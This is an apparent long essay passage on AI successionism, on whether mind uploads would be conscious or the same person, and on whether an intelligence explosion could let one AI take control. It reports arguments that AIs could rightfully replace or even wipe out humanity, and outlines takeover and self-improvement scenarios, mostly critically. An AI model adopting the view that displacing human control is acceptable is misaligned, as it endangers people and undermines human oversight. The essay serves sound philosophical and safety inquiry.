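Even kinship with AIs would do little to settle whether being succeeded by them is a loss. In September 2025 the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award that year, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing it power. Patel thought parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president but could reasonably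 try to make him honest and unwilling to do harm.

Hanson suspects that fear of AI is partly a prejudice against strangers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took this suspicion seriously in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a series of essays from 2024. He began with Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaskan grizzly bears and spent his summers among them until one killed him. Carlsmith wanted people to approach AIs gently, as possible fellow creatures, while remembering that a creature that deserves respect can still be dangerous.

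### Better lives than ours

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives an argument for replacing humanity that does not rely on kinship. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary prejudice. He points out that evolution shaped us to survive, whether or not we enjoyed life.

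Shiller's moral premise starts from the widely accepted view that it is wrong to enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. This wrong is hard to explain because a major climate policy affects who meets whom, and so who is born. The people living in a hotter world in 2200 might never have existed under a different policy, and if their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, that must be because it leads to worse lives than other people would have had. Shiller argues that the same reasoning gives us grounds to choose better lives. He concludes that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who they are.

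Humans need a lot of land, food and energy. If the same resources could support artificial minds with much better lives, Shiller's principle implies that we should eventually stop having human children and let the species die out. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation might be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty, but says it would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do.

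The successors he describes are caring, loyal, wise and good-humoured, so they would share most of the values people worry about losing. He would have no reason to accept a paperclip maximiser or a machine that felt nothing. His argument also depends on designers being able to give a mind whatever character they choose, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will fail to do this.

Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. He grants that they might, but argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had just the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial people any flaws that would benefit them. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he expects that to be harder because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to fix, and improved humans would still need farmland. He also considers the objection that humans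 add to the world's diversity, and replies that artificial minds could be far more varied and that a token number of humans could remain.

That concession weakens the case for extinction more than he seems to notice. Suppose artificial minds get ten times as much wellbeing as humans from the same resources, and that devoting everything to them would produce 1,000 units. Reserving 1% of the resources for humans would produce

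990 + 1 = 991 units,

a loss of less than 1%. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, which is a fair-sized country. If people's wish for humanity to continue has any weight, sparing a country that size looks well worth the price.

Daniel Faggella, whose interview series on life after humanity includes the episode *Richard Sutton*, asks what would make a successor "worthy", by which he means so much more capable and morally valuable than we are that we should be glad for it to shape the future in our place. He says it would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers, so a machine that repeated one task forever wouldn't qualify. In a remark that Kulveit quotes, Faggella wrote of a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents", though being more capable than rodents hasn't made humans good at looking after them.

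The philosopher Bernard Williams replied to this sort of ranking in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), though he was mainly thinking about animals. He denied that preferring humans is like racism. Racists usually feel they have to justify their preference with a further claim, for example about intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason that people give openly and others understand. Williams also thought that there is no cosmic standard of how much humans matter, so we aren't ignoring one when we judge things from a human point of view. He imagined fair-minded, far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us, and he thought the only question left at that point would be which side you were on.

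This is a good reply to people who speak on behalf of the cosmos. Sutton, for example, asked Patel to take the universe's point of view, from which he sees designed minds as the latest great stage in a series that began with dust and stars. In Price's essay, he says that if humans were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, it would be OK for AIs to wipe them out.

Williams's argument is weaker against Shiller, who appeals to the wellbeing of the artificial people. They would have their own point of view, and loyalty to our own kind wouldn't excuse treating them badly. But they don't exist yet, so deciding not to create them would wrong nobody in particular. Shiller therefore has to compare whole futures, and someone could accept that the one he favors is happier and still think that loyalty to existing people and their children should also count.

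### Minds whose aims we can't judge

Christiano was much less certain than Shiller about what AIs would be like. He asked which "unaligned" AIs, meaning ones that aren't trying to do what humans want, would make good successors. He set a demanding test. Would he rather give the AI control of the world, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction? If a future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, the gamble is worth

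0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

A good successor would therefore have to achieve at least nine-tenths of what an aligned AI could.

When he forced himself to guess, Christiano estimated that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would make up for about 25% of the value people lose by failing to align them. He added that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. At 25%, a typical unaligned AI falls far short of his test, though some might pass it.

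*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) questions the usual pessimism about such AIs, arguing that it arises largely because people picture a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random preferences. The evidence for this is the author's own Twitter poll, which shows what people imagine rather than what AIs would want. The post is right that a system trained on human material needn't have random aims.

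Christiano's example of a good successor is an intelligent species evolved in a simulation. A civilisation that can't align its AI could simulate the evolution of such a species, check that it would do the same for others, and then give it control. The check would exclude species that would take a world without giving one up. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain another's, which Christiano thought much better than accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

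Christiano called the idea "completely insane" and admitted that it was a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. One difficulty is that the simulated species would have to run a simulation of its own, with another inside that, so no computer could run every layer in full. Somebody would have to predict the species' behaviour from a simpler simulation and might get it wrong. The example still shows what would persuade Christiano to trust an alien mind. It would have to come from roughly the process that produced us and follow something like the golden rule.

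Some readers replied that such a successor would be good only because it shared important values with us, so it would be aligned in the sense that matters. That seems right, and it makes Christiano's view similar to that of Yudkowsky, who would also welcome strange beings if they had the right values.

Christiano also warned against confusing kindness to an AI with approval of its plans. A conscious AI might deserve good treatment and still have terrible aims, and we could treat it well without giving it power. He worried that developers would build AIs that were extremely good at arousing sympathy, and that anyone who opposed giving them power would then look like a moral monster.

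Sutton's arguments sometimes mix the two questions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes his view that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. In Price's essay, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. These may be good reasons to treat AIs better, but they don't show that AIs would do anything worthwhile with the galaxy.

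### Succession as something nobody can stop

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond human-level intelligence and build superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

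The middle steps resemble Chalmers's premises without his allowance for disasters or deliberate efforts to stop. The last step is the most open to doubt, because the cleverest humans mostly don't run the world, although the gap between a superintelligence and everyone else would be far larger than any gap between people. The conclusion also covers augmented humans, who might keep most human values.

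An inevitable outcome can still be bad. Astronomers can expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day without looking forward to it. Sutton accepts this, and told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. He still encourages people to feel positive about it, because it would complete humanity's long effort to understand the mind and because he thinks the world today is "pretty bad". Patel replied that even someone living in Russia under a failing tsar should have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before joining it.

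Sutton takes pride in "designed intelligence", which he contrasts with children, whom we can have without understanding how their minds work. Present AI systems don't fit that description very well, because developers train them without fully understanding the result. Patel worried about handing so much power to such systems so quickly.

Sutton would accept successors only if the change were voluntary rather than imposed. If that means everyone has to agree, it would rule out almost any succession likely to happen soon. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted AIs to inherit it instead would have to use force or trickery. The condition is also hard to reconcile with what Sutton told Price about AIs wiping out humanity for the good of the universe.

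Sutton's argument is stronger when he criticises attempts to control the distant future. People disagree about how the world should develop, he said, and if everyone insists on their own plan there will be conflict. Carlsmith shared some of this discomfort. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, then other humans are dangerous too, and each of us has a reason to seize control before they do. He preferred to rely on tolerance, fair boundaries and shared power. But those arrangements only work if successors respect them, so we still need to care what an AI values.

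### Why the idea appeals

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but most of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about why it might spread whether or not it is true. Many people building advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction and want to be on the winning side. The belief that AIs are our rightful heirs relieves these tensions by presenting the catastrophe as progress and its builders as heroes. Kulveit expects the belief to appeal most to people close to AI development. He adds that chatbots may also spread it, since those that claim to be conscious can win people's protection.

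This is a plausible story, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to test it. A comforting belief can still be true, and the opposite belief offers comfort too. Shiller suggests that people who recoil from replacement show the same sort of bias as people who favour their own sex or race. Each side can explain away the other's view in this way, but doing so doesn't establish which successors would be good.

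The disagreement already has practical effects. In an interview recorded in June 2026 and summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Jasmine Sun said it was hard to advance safety policy when prominent people in AI couldn't even agree that humans should stay in control.

Kulveit's direct arguments against succession don't depend on anyone's psychology. He allows that a future humanity might choose to hand over to something else, but thinks people often use that possibility to defend the much worse successions that are likely if nobody prevents them. He argues that humans could first become far wiser, individually and together, and then decide whether to hand over. Since we don't yet understand consciousness or value, replacing ourselves now might destroy things we haven't learned to recognise. Similarly, Christiano wanted an aligned AI because it would leave people free to think longer before doing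 anything irreversible.

Even on Shiller's view, waiting would sacrifice very little. If his artificial utopia could last a million years, starting it a century late would lose 0.01% of it, whereas nobody could undo human extinction if it turned out to be a mistake. But waiting works only if everyone who could build a successor is willing to wait or can be forced to, and Sutton's argument begins with the observation that nobody can force them.

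## The case that an uploaded world might contain no one

Shiller's argument for replacing humanity assumes that artificial minds would be conscious. If they weren't, nobody would be there to enjoy his better future. The same doubt applies to uploads, however accurate. An upload could keep a person's values, act on them and describe feelings movingly, yet feel nothing. Bostrom called a society of such minds "uninhabited".

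Uploads might also be conscious without being us. If so, uploading everybody by slicing up their brains would kill eight billion people and fill the world with different ones. Someone can hold either fear without the other, but only a lack of consciousness would leave the world with no one in it. Closer To Truth's *Virtual Immortality* criticizes enthusiasts for arguing about when uploading will arrive while assuming that advanced enough machines will be conscious.

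### Searle's objection to machine thought

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known reason to doubt that any computer could think. Agar (2011) retells his "Chinese Room" story in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with an enormous rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, which look like squiggles to him, and he looks up which squiggles to write in reply. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he thinks the room doesn't either. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing, however powerful it is.

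A common reply is that in an upload, the whole emulated brain would do the thinking, while the chip would only follow rules, as Searle does in the Chinese room. Searle is unconvinced because he regards mental states as biological. *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) quotes a passage in which he lists consciousness alongside growth, digestion and the secretion of bile.

*Mind uploading* (Pigliucci, 2014), a chapter of the same collection, is also pessimistic. According to a critical commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Pigliucci warns against mistaking a simulation of a process for something that performs it. A computer model of photosynthesis, for example, doesn't turn sunlight into food. He accepts that silicon neurons might produce consciousness, but neurons have to grow, form synapses and respond to chemical signals, which most materials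 can't do. The commentary adds that engineers can build an artificial heart because they can learn everything they need to know about its function from outside, which isn't true of consciousness.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an extract from *The Singularity*, grants that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts work together. He thinks the same is true of being conscious. No one knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, so he sees no reason to favour neurons.

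### Theories that depend on the hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different objection. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole, beyond what they do separately. That depends on the hardware rather than the program. In a conventional computer, each component affects only a few others at a time, so supporters of the theory conclude that the machine has almost no consciousness, even when running a perfect emulation. They allow that a chip physically connected like a brain might be conscious. Many researchers reject the theory, but if it is right, the choice of computer could determine whether an uploaded world contains anyone conscious.

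Some recent writers connect consciousness with life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on the way living bodies regulate and maintain themselves, and that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of. Wang, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, holds that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in a particular physical system, and that copying the system's structure cannot transfer them. He thinks uploaders face a dilemma, because the survival of an unconscious upload is worthless, and a conscious upload's consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me".

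Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, describes an experiment that the philosopher Ned Block uses to support a biological view of consciousness. Experimenters briefly show people three rows of four letters. People asked for all the letters can report only three or four. But if the experimenters pick out one row after the letters have gone, people can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is, so they seem to have seen all twelve. Block concludes that experience contains more than the mind can report or use, so being available for use can't be what makes a mental state conscious. He thinks the brain's biology must be what makes it conscious.

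Other philosophers dispute that reading. Even if Block is right, the result counts only against theories that equate consciousness with availability for use. The extra letters must be stored briefly, or people couldn't report them when cued. A good emulation would reproduce that storage too and get the same score on the test.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main argument starts from a perfect upload, in which every artificial part responds to its inputs exactly as the original would. Suppose tiny robots replace the patient's neurons one at a time while she is awake. Each new part sends its neighbours the same signals as the old one, so she behaves as she would have without the replacement and says at every stage that she is conscious.

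Chalmers finds it very unlikely that her consciousness would vanish all at once when the robots replace some crucial part. The robots could replace that part in ten smaller steps, and her consciousness would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them. If it vanished at one, they could divide that step too. If it kept vanishing suddenly however finely they divided the steps, her whole inner life would have to depend on a single neuron or something even smaller.

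Her consciousness might instead fade gradually. Halfway through, she would still be conscious but have much poorer experiences. She might see a sunset in black and white, call it red and sincerely believe that it looked as red as ever. Her reasoning would work perfectly, yet she would be badly wrong about what she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this hard to believe as well.

The remaining possibility is that she stays conscious at every step, and so is still conscious after the last one, when she is entirely artificial.

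Agar thinks the fading that Chalmers rejects is plausible. He compares it to Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. If an implant took over each ability as it was lost, they would never fail in this way and might never notice that their minds were shrinking.

Real patients can be badly wrong about their own experience. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. However, they have brain damage, and their behaviour reveals the mistake because they walk into furniture. Nobody has found a person who is that mistaken but whose reasoning and behaviour are intact, though nobody has replaced a person's neurons with silicon either. Chalmers has at least shown that opponents who support integrated information theory have to accept that the patient's consciousness would fade or disappear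 without her ever noticing as silicon replaced her neurons.

### Agar's wager

Agar thinks people should refuse to upload even if they believe Searle is probably wrong. His argument resembles Pascal's wager. People who upload gain a far longer and cleverer life if uploads are conscious, but if uploads aren't conscious, those who destroy their brains in the process die. In Agar's example, someone is 80% confident that computers can think. That is enough confidence to defend the claim in a seminar, but uploading would still have a 20% chance of killing them.

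The wager depends on what the person would be giving up. Call the value of a long life with a biological brain 100, and the value of death 0. At 80% confidence, uploading is the better bet only if

0.8 × *U* > 100, so *U* > 125,

where *U* is the value of a successful uploaded life. Agar has to argue that *U* is lower than that, which sounds odd if uploading could make someone millions of times more intelligent. He replies that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although each is worth $100,000 on average. The smaller prize already buys most of what they want. Milder enhancements would similarly let people live much longer, learn languages easily and play better bridge. More extreme ones might even make parents stop caring about their children.

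Agar also expects medicine to conquer ageing before anyone can upload, so candidates for uploading would have centuries of healthy life to lose. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, because he accepts that uploading could be rational for someone dying of an untreatable disease. If medicine progresses slowly, many people could be in that position.

His wager is about one person's decision, but the danger is greater if everyone uploads, because this particular risk affects either every upload or none. If a new operation has a 20% risk of death, about four in five patients usually survive. But if there is a 20% chance that computers can't be conscious, a civilisation that uploaded all its members would face a 20% chance of losing everyone.

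### Three ways to upload, and two Daves

Even if uploads are conscious, the people who were scanned may be dead. Chalmers imagines a twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if somebody kills Chalmers, the twin's survival doesn't save him. Copying the organisation of a brain might therefore preserve consciousness without preserving the person.

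Philosophers disagree about what keeps someone the same person over time. On biological views, a living brain or body has to survive. On psychological views, memories, beliefs and character have to continue in the right way. On closest-continuer views, a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough. These views differ on whether a person would survive the main ways of uploading.

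| Method | Biological view | Psychological view | Closest-continuer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive: technicians slice and scan the brain | The person dies | The person survives as the upload | The person survives as the upload |
| Non-destructive: a scanner leaves the brain intact | The person survives in the original body | Both have a claim to be the person | The person survives in the original body |
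| Gradual: devices replace the brain bit by bit | The person dies at some point | The person survives | The person survives |

In the survey of philosophers that Shulman cited, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view thought the duplicated person would survive, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological view. The survey didn't ask about uploading.

Non-destructive uploading is the hardest case for the psychological view. Suppose technicians scan Dave and leave him unharmed, so that there are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and have his character. But they can't both be identical to Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, and only one of them is inside a computer. Psychological continuity therefore can't be enough for identity.

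Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. Pigliucci asks why destroying the original should turn the copy into the original, and concludes that destructive uploading is suicide. IEET's commentary calls this conclusion hasty, noting that Chalmers had already considered the same argument and that Pigliucci doesn't address gradual uploading.

On the closest-continuer view, Dave does survive as DigiDave if the technicians destroy his brain. But then whether DigiDave is Dave could depend on whether a power cut stopped them from destroying it, even though the power cut would change nothing about DigiDave. Chalmers prefers an answer based on Derek Parfit's work, that Dave survives as both men without being identical to either, and that survival is what we should care about, though this doesn't settle which of them would keep Dave's house.

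Gradual uploading leads to the opposite conclusion, that the person survives. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work identically. No single replacement seems likely to kill him, so after 100 months he is apparently still Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds. If he survives at all of those speeds, it seems he should also survive an instant replacement, which is destructive uploading. One answer is that the intermediate stages matter, as they seem to when shipwrights replace a ship's planks over the years instead of building a duplicate.

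Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive destructive uploading, though he would hesitate to try it, and he is reasonably confident that they could survive gradual uploading. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about instant uploading and think gradual uploading raises exactly the same issues. Destroying a brain over 100 months still destroys it, although ordinary brains also replace much of their matter over the years. The dispute is partly about whether replacing neurons with chips is more like that natural turnover or a slow death.

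Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses a proposal by Watanabe that might preserve consciousness without replacing neurons one by one. An artificial bridge would join a biological half of the brain to an artificial half so that their consciousness could merge. The artificial halves might later work on their own, but if the biological halves also kept working, there would again be two versions of the same person.

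### Walker's types and tokens

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks both sides are partly right. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, philosophers say there are twenty tokens of one type. Walker applies this distinction to people, arguing that destructive uploading destroys a token, the particular physical person, but preserves the type, just as *Hamlet* survived the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript. A thousand uploads of Walker would be a thousand tokens of the Walker type, and nobody would have to decide which was the real one.

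Walker supports this with two thought experiments. In the first, you will have a stroke tonight that destroys many of your memories and dulls your intelligence. Aliens can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of you may live. Most people he asked would rather the replica survived. In the second, aliens have secretly replaced everyone's body each night to save them from radiation. If we learned this, few of us would conclude that we were born this morning and that our children were somebody else's.

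The stroke case is more persuasive about what people value in themselves than about survival. A parent might choose the replica because their children would be better off with it. Walker tries to rule this out by stipulating that the choice is purely selfish, but people may find it hard to answer as if that were true.

The comparison with *Hamlet* also leaves out what makes death frightening, because a burning book has no experiences to lose and each upload does. Walker accepts that losing a token is a real loss, but he thinks immortality and enhancement could justify it. On his account, destructively uploading everyone would preserve eight billion types at the loss of their original tokens. Human values could continue in such a world, but the people who first held them might reasonably refuse to be uploaded.

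### What imperfect copying changes

Gradual replacement looks safe because each new part works exactly like the old one. Suppose instead that each monthly replacement costs Dave 1% of whatever memories and character he still has. After 100 months he would have

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of them. He might seem like himself from one month to the next, and still end up as somebody his wife barely recognised. If survival comes in degrees, a hundred small losses can add up to something close to death.

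Nobody has a convincing figure for how much a person can lose and still be the same person. People forget most of their early childhood and change a good deal between 20 and 70, and we don't usually say that they have died. Walker's view has the same difficulty, since a copy of *Hamlet* with a few misprints is still *Hamlet*, but a rewrite with a happy ending is not. A closest-continuer theorist must also set a minimum for how much is preserved. Otherwise, once Dave's brain was gone, even a very poor copy could count as Dave if no better one existed.

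Character may matter more than memory. Mandelbaum considers an upload made only from a connectome, which would leave out the chemicals that help make people excited or calm. He asks whether a copy that was a "sickly sloth" could be you if you were full of energy. If the scan left the original brain intact, a poor copy would at least make the two-Daves problem easier, because only BioDave would have a good claim to be Dave.

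A low-fidelity copy could also lack consciousness. Mandelbaum argues that consciousness depends either on biology itself, in which case no program is enough, or on functions below the level of whole neurons, which a copy of the wiring would miss. Chalmers's argument does not rule out this loss, because it covers only parts that duplicate how the originals work.

An upload that had lost its feelings might be easy to spot. Mandelbaum thinks wanting something may involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no motives and do nothing. He suggests it might not even have beliefs, and would be no more than a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control.

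The builders would probably patch a faulty upload with artificial parts until it behaved normally. If those parts produced the right behaviour without whatever makes people feel, the upload would only seem cured. An imperfect copy could therefore be unconscious even if Chalmers is right that a perfect one wouldn't be.

Speed might have a similar effect. Agar points out that unconscious mental work, such as keeping our balance, is much faster than conscious thought, and he wonders whether consciousness has a speed limit. If Chalmers is right, running the same organisation faster would not affect consciousness, but changing the organisation to make it run faster could.

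### What an upload could tell us

Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because a perfect copy would produce the same words as the original whether or not it felt anything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Agar is criticising, expects uploads to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who doubts they are conscious. Agar replies that Searle would expect the same behaviour.

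Suppose you are 80% confident that a perfect upload is conscious, and you expect it to say so in either case. After it speaks, your confidence should be

(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8,

which is where you started.

If an upload said it was conscious, that would show that whatever makes people say they are conscious also works in the upload. This would convince someone who thinks that process *is* consciousness, but it wouldn't convince Searle.

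A complaint from an upload would be more informative than silence. If the upload said that music now sounded lifeless or that pain no longer bothered it, its builders would know that something had changed, because a perfect copy would describe its experiences as the original did. Silence is reassuring only if nobody has trained or edited the upload not to complain.

Agar also describes a smaller test in which surgeons remove the part of your brain that does arithmetic, keep it safe, put in an implant and ask whether multiplying five by five feels any different. You might well say no, but the implant could be calculating without any experience and passing the answer to the part of you that is still conscious.

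Chalmers expects people to stop worrying once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He thinks the suggestion that these people feel nothing would come to sound like prejudice. This is a plausible prediction about public opinion, but people would reach the same opinion, and upload themselves with just as little hesitation, if the uploads felt nothing.

An upload can't settle whether it is the same person as the original by saying "It's me", even if others check its memories and character against records and find that they match. Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, describes what could happen if the original survives. The upload feels certain that the procedure worked, while the person in the original body is equally certain that it failed. If the procedure destroys the original, only the upload can be asked.

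## Would one successor take control, and would it be an AI or an upload?

The doubts about whether uploads would be conscious matter most if uploads end up running the world, but an AI could take control before anyone has built an upload, or power could stay divided among many minds. Whether one mind takes control also affects how dangerous the earlier scenarios are, because Yudkowsky's mind without boredom and Bostrom's transcending upload would each ruin the future only if it got far ahead of everyone else and stayed there.

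### How a small lead could become a large one

An AI developer six months ahead of its rivals has a commercial advantage, but not one that would let it take over the world. A six-month lead would matter much more if AI systems were designing their successors and progress had become very fast. Suppose that a single scale could measure ability, and that the leader and its rivals all improve at the same rate.

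| Time it takes ability to double | Leader's advantage from a six-month head start |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

With a two-year doubling time, a few rivals acting together could easily outmatch the leader. With a one-month doubling time they probably couldn't.

*The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, reports an older estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson of how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%. His median was 2.9 years, and he gave an 80% chance that it would take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. A six-month lead would last for more than 60% of the transition if it took 0.8 years, but only 4% if it took 12.5 years.

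Fast progress doesn't guarantee a single winner. Two projects might be only a week apart, or a rival might steal the leader's system. If progress is slow, a project would need something besides its technical lead to take control, such as an army or many allies.

### The argument over an intelligence explosion

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows is the design effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. Once the AI does most of its own design work, it supplies more effort as it gets smarter. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In one version of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

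The philosopher David Thorstad disputes these figures from Bostrom's book in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, and doubts only that growth would stay so fast for so long. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. He thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who looked for them.

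He also expects bottlenecks. If a machine could do nine-tenths of a job instantly but the last tenth took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, and physical laws limit how small transistors can get.

Finally, Thorstad points out that huge increases in computing power have produced fairly modest increases in performance. Chess programs' ratings have risen at a steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad thinks this history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising, whereas Bostrom assumed it would fall quickly.

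Chalmers's version of the argument relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped produce the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

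The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements can continue forever without passing a fixed limit, just as 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least some fixed amount. That answers the arithmetic objection but leaves open whether such generations would keep arriving, which Thorstad doubts.

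Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's reasoning implies that a singularity has already happened. He drew on Bostrom's argument that if advanced civilisations run many simulated worlds, most minds like ours live in simulations. Superintelligent beings would then have created our world, and Prinz suggested that they would destroy us before we became clever enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics, so they would have little to fear from worlds they weren't watching.

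Prinz also thought we might destroy ourselves first through war, disease or environmental damage. Chalmers accepted this, since his argument already allowed for disasters. Neither of Prinz's points concerns how fast the feedback loop would run.

Thorstad's case is much stronger against infinite growth than against a takeover. A machine wouldn't have to be as far above us as we are above mice to win a war or control an economy, and a few years of fast growth might be enough. His semiconductor example could also support the possibility of such growth. Companies kept adding researchers and money, so progress continued for four decades despite an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. If AI systems could do research, a developer could add the equivalent of many more researchers in weeks, although it couldn't add chips or laboratories nearly as quickly.

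### The evidence from 2026

AI developers now use their own systems for much of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted that May. Anthropic says AI is speeding up its research. It also says full self-improvement, in which a system designs its successor without human help, is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

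The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If writing code took up a third of a researcher's day and Claude did all of it instantly, the researcher would work only 1.5 times as fast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects this sort of friction to dominate. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that adding more AI agents to a problem will produce more and more repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

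The most careful attempt to measure the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They do so directly, because researchers build on earlier ideas but have also used up the easy ones. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help with research. The paper measures each effect as the percentage change that follows from a 1% change, and progress accelerates by itself if

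direct effect + (algorithms on AI ability × AI ability on discovery) > 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows down. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that the same gain in capability sped up discovery by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI could help a great deal with research without starting an explosion, and that a moderate increase in its usefulness could start one.

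The economists made their own estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for AI ability. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, while gains of 15% would multiply it by about 4. AI therefore seems to be speeding up its own development, but too little to sustain an acceleration, though the gain per point has been rising.

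Both figures are uncertain. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering need not mean faster research. An average over the period since coding agents appeared could also understate the effect of the newest systems. In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the economists, who both work at the research organisation METR, called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

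Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow ability at AI research from the broad ability that affects the rest of the world. A system might become very good at making training more efficient but remain poor at running a company or winning a war. An explosion in narrow ability alone wouldn't put anyone in control of the future. The loop could also accelerate for a time, then stall for lack of data, chips or human judgement about which experiments are worth running.

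This evidence makes a sudden takeover by one AI look less likely at present, but it is little reassurance about the next few years. The calculation also covers AI progress in general, so it doesn't show whether the leading developer is widening its lead.

### When a human emulation could arrive

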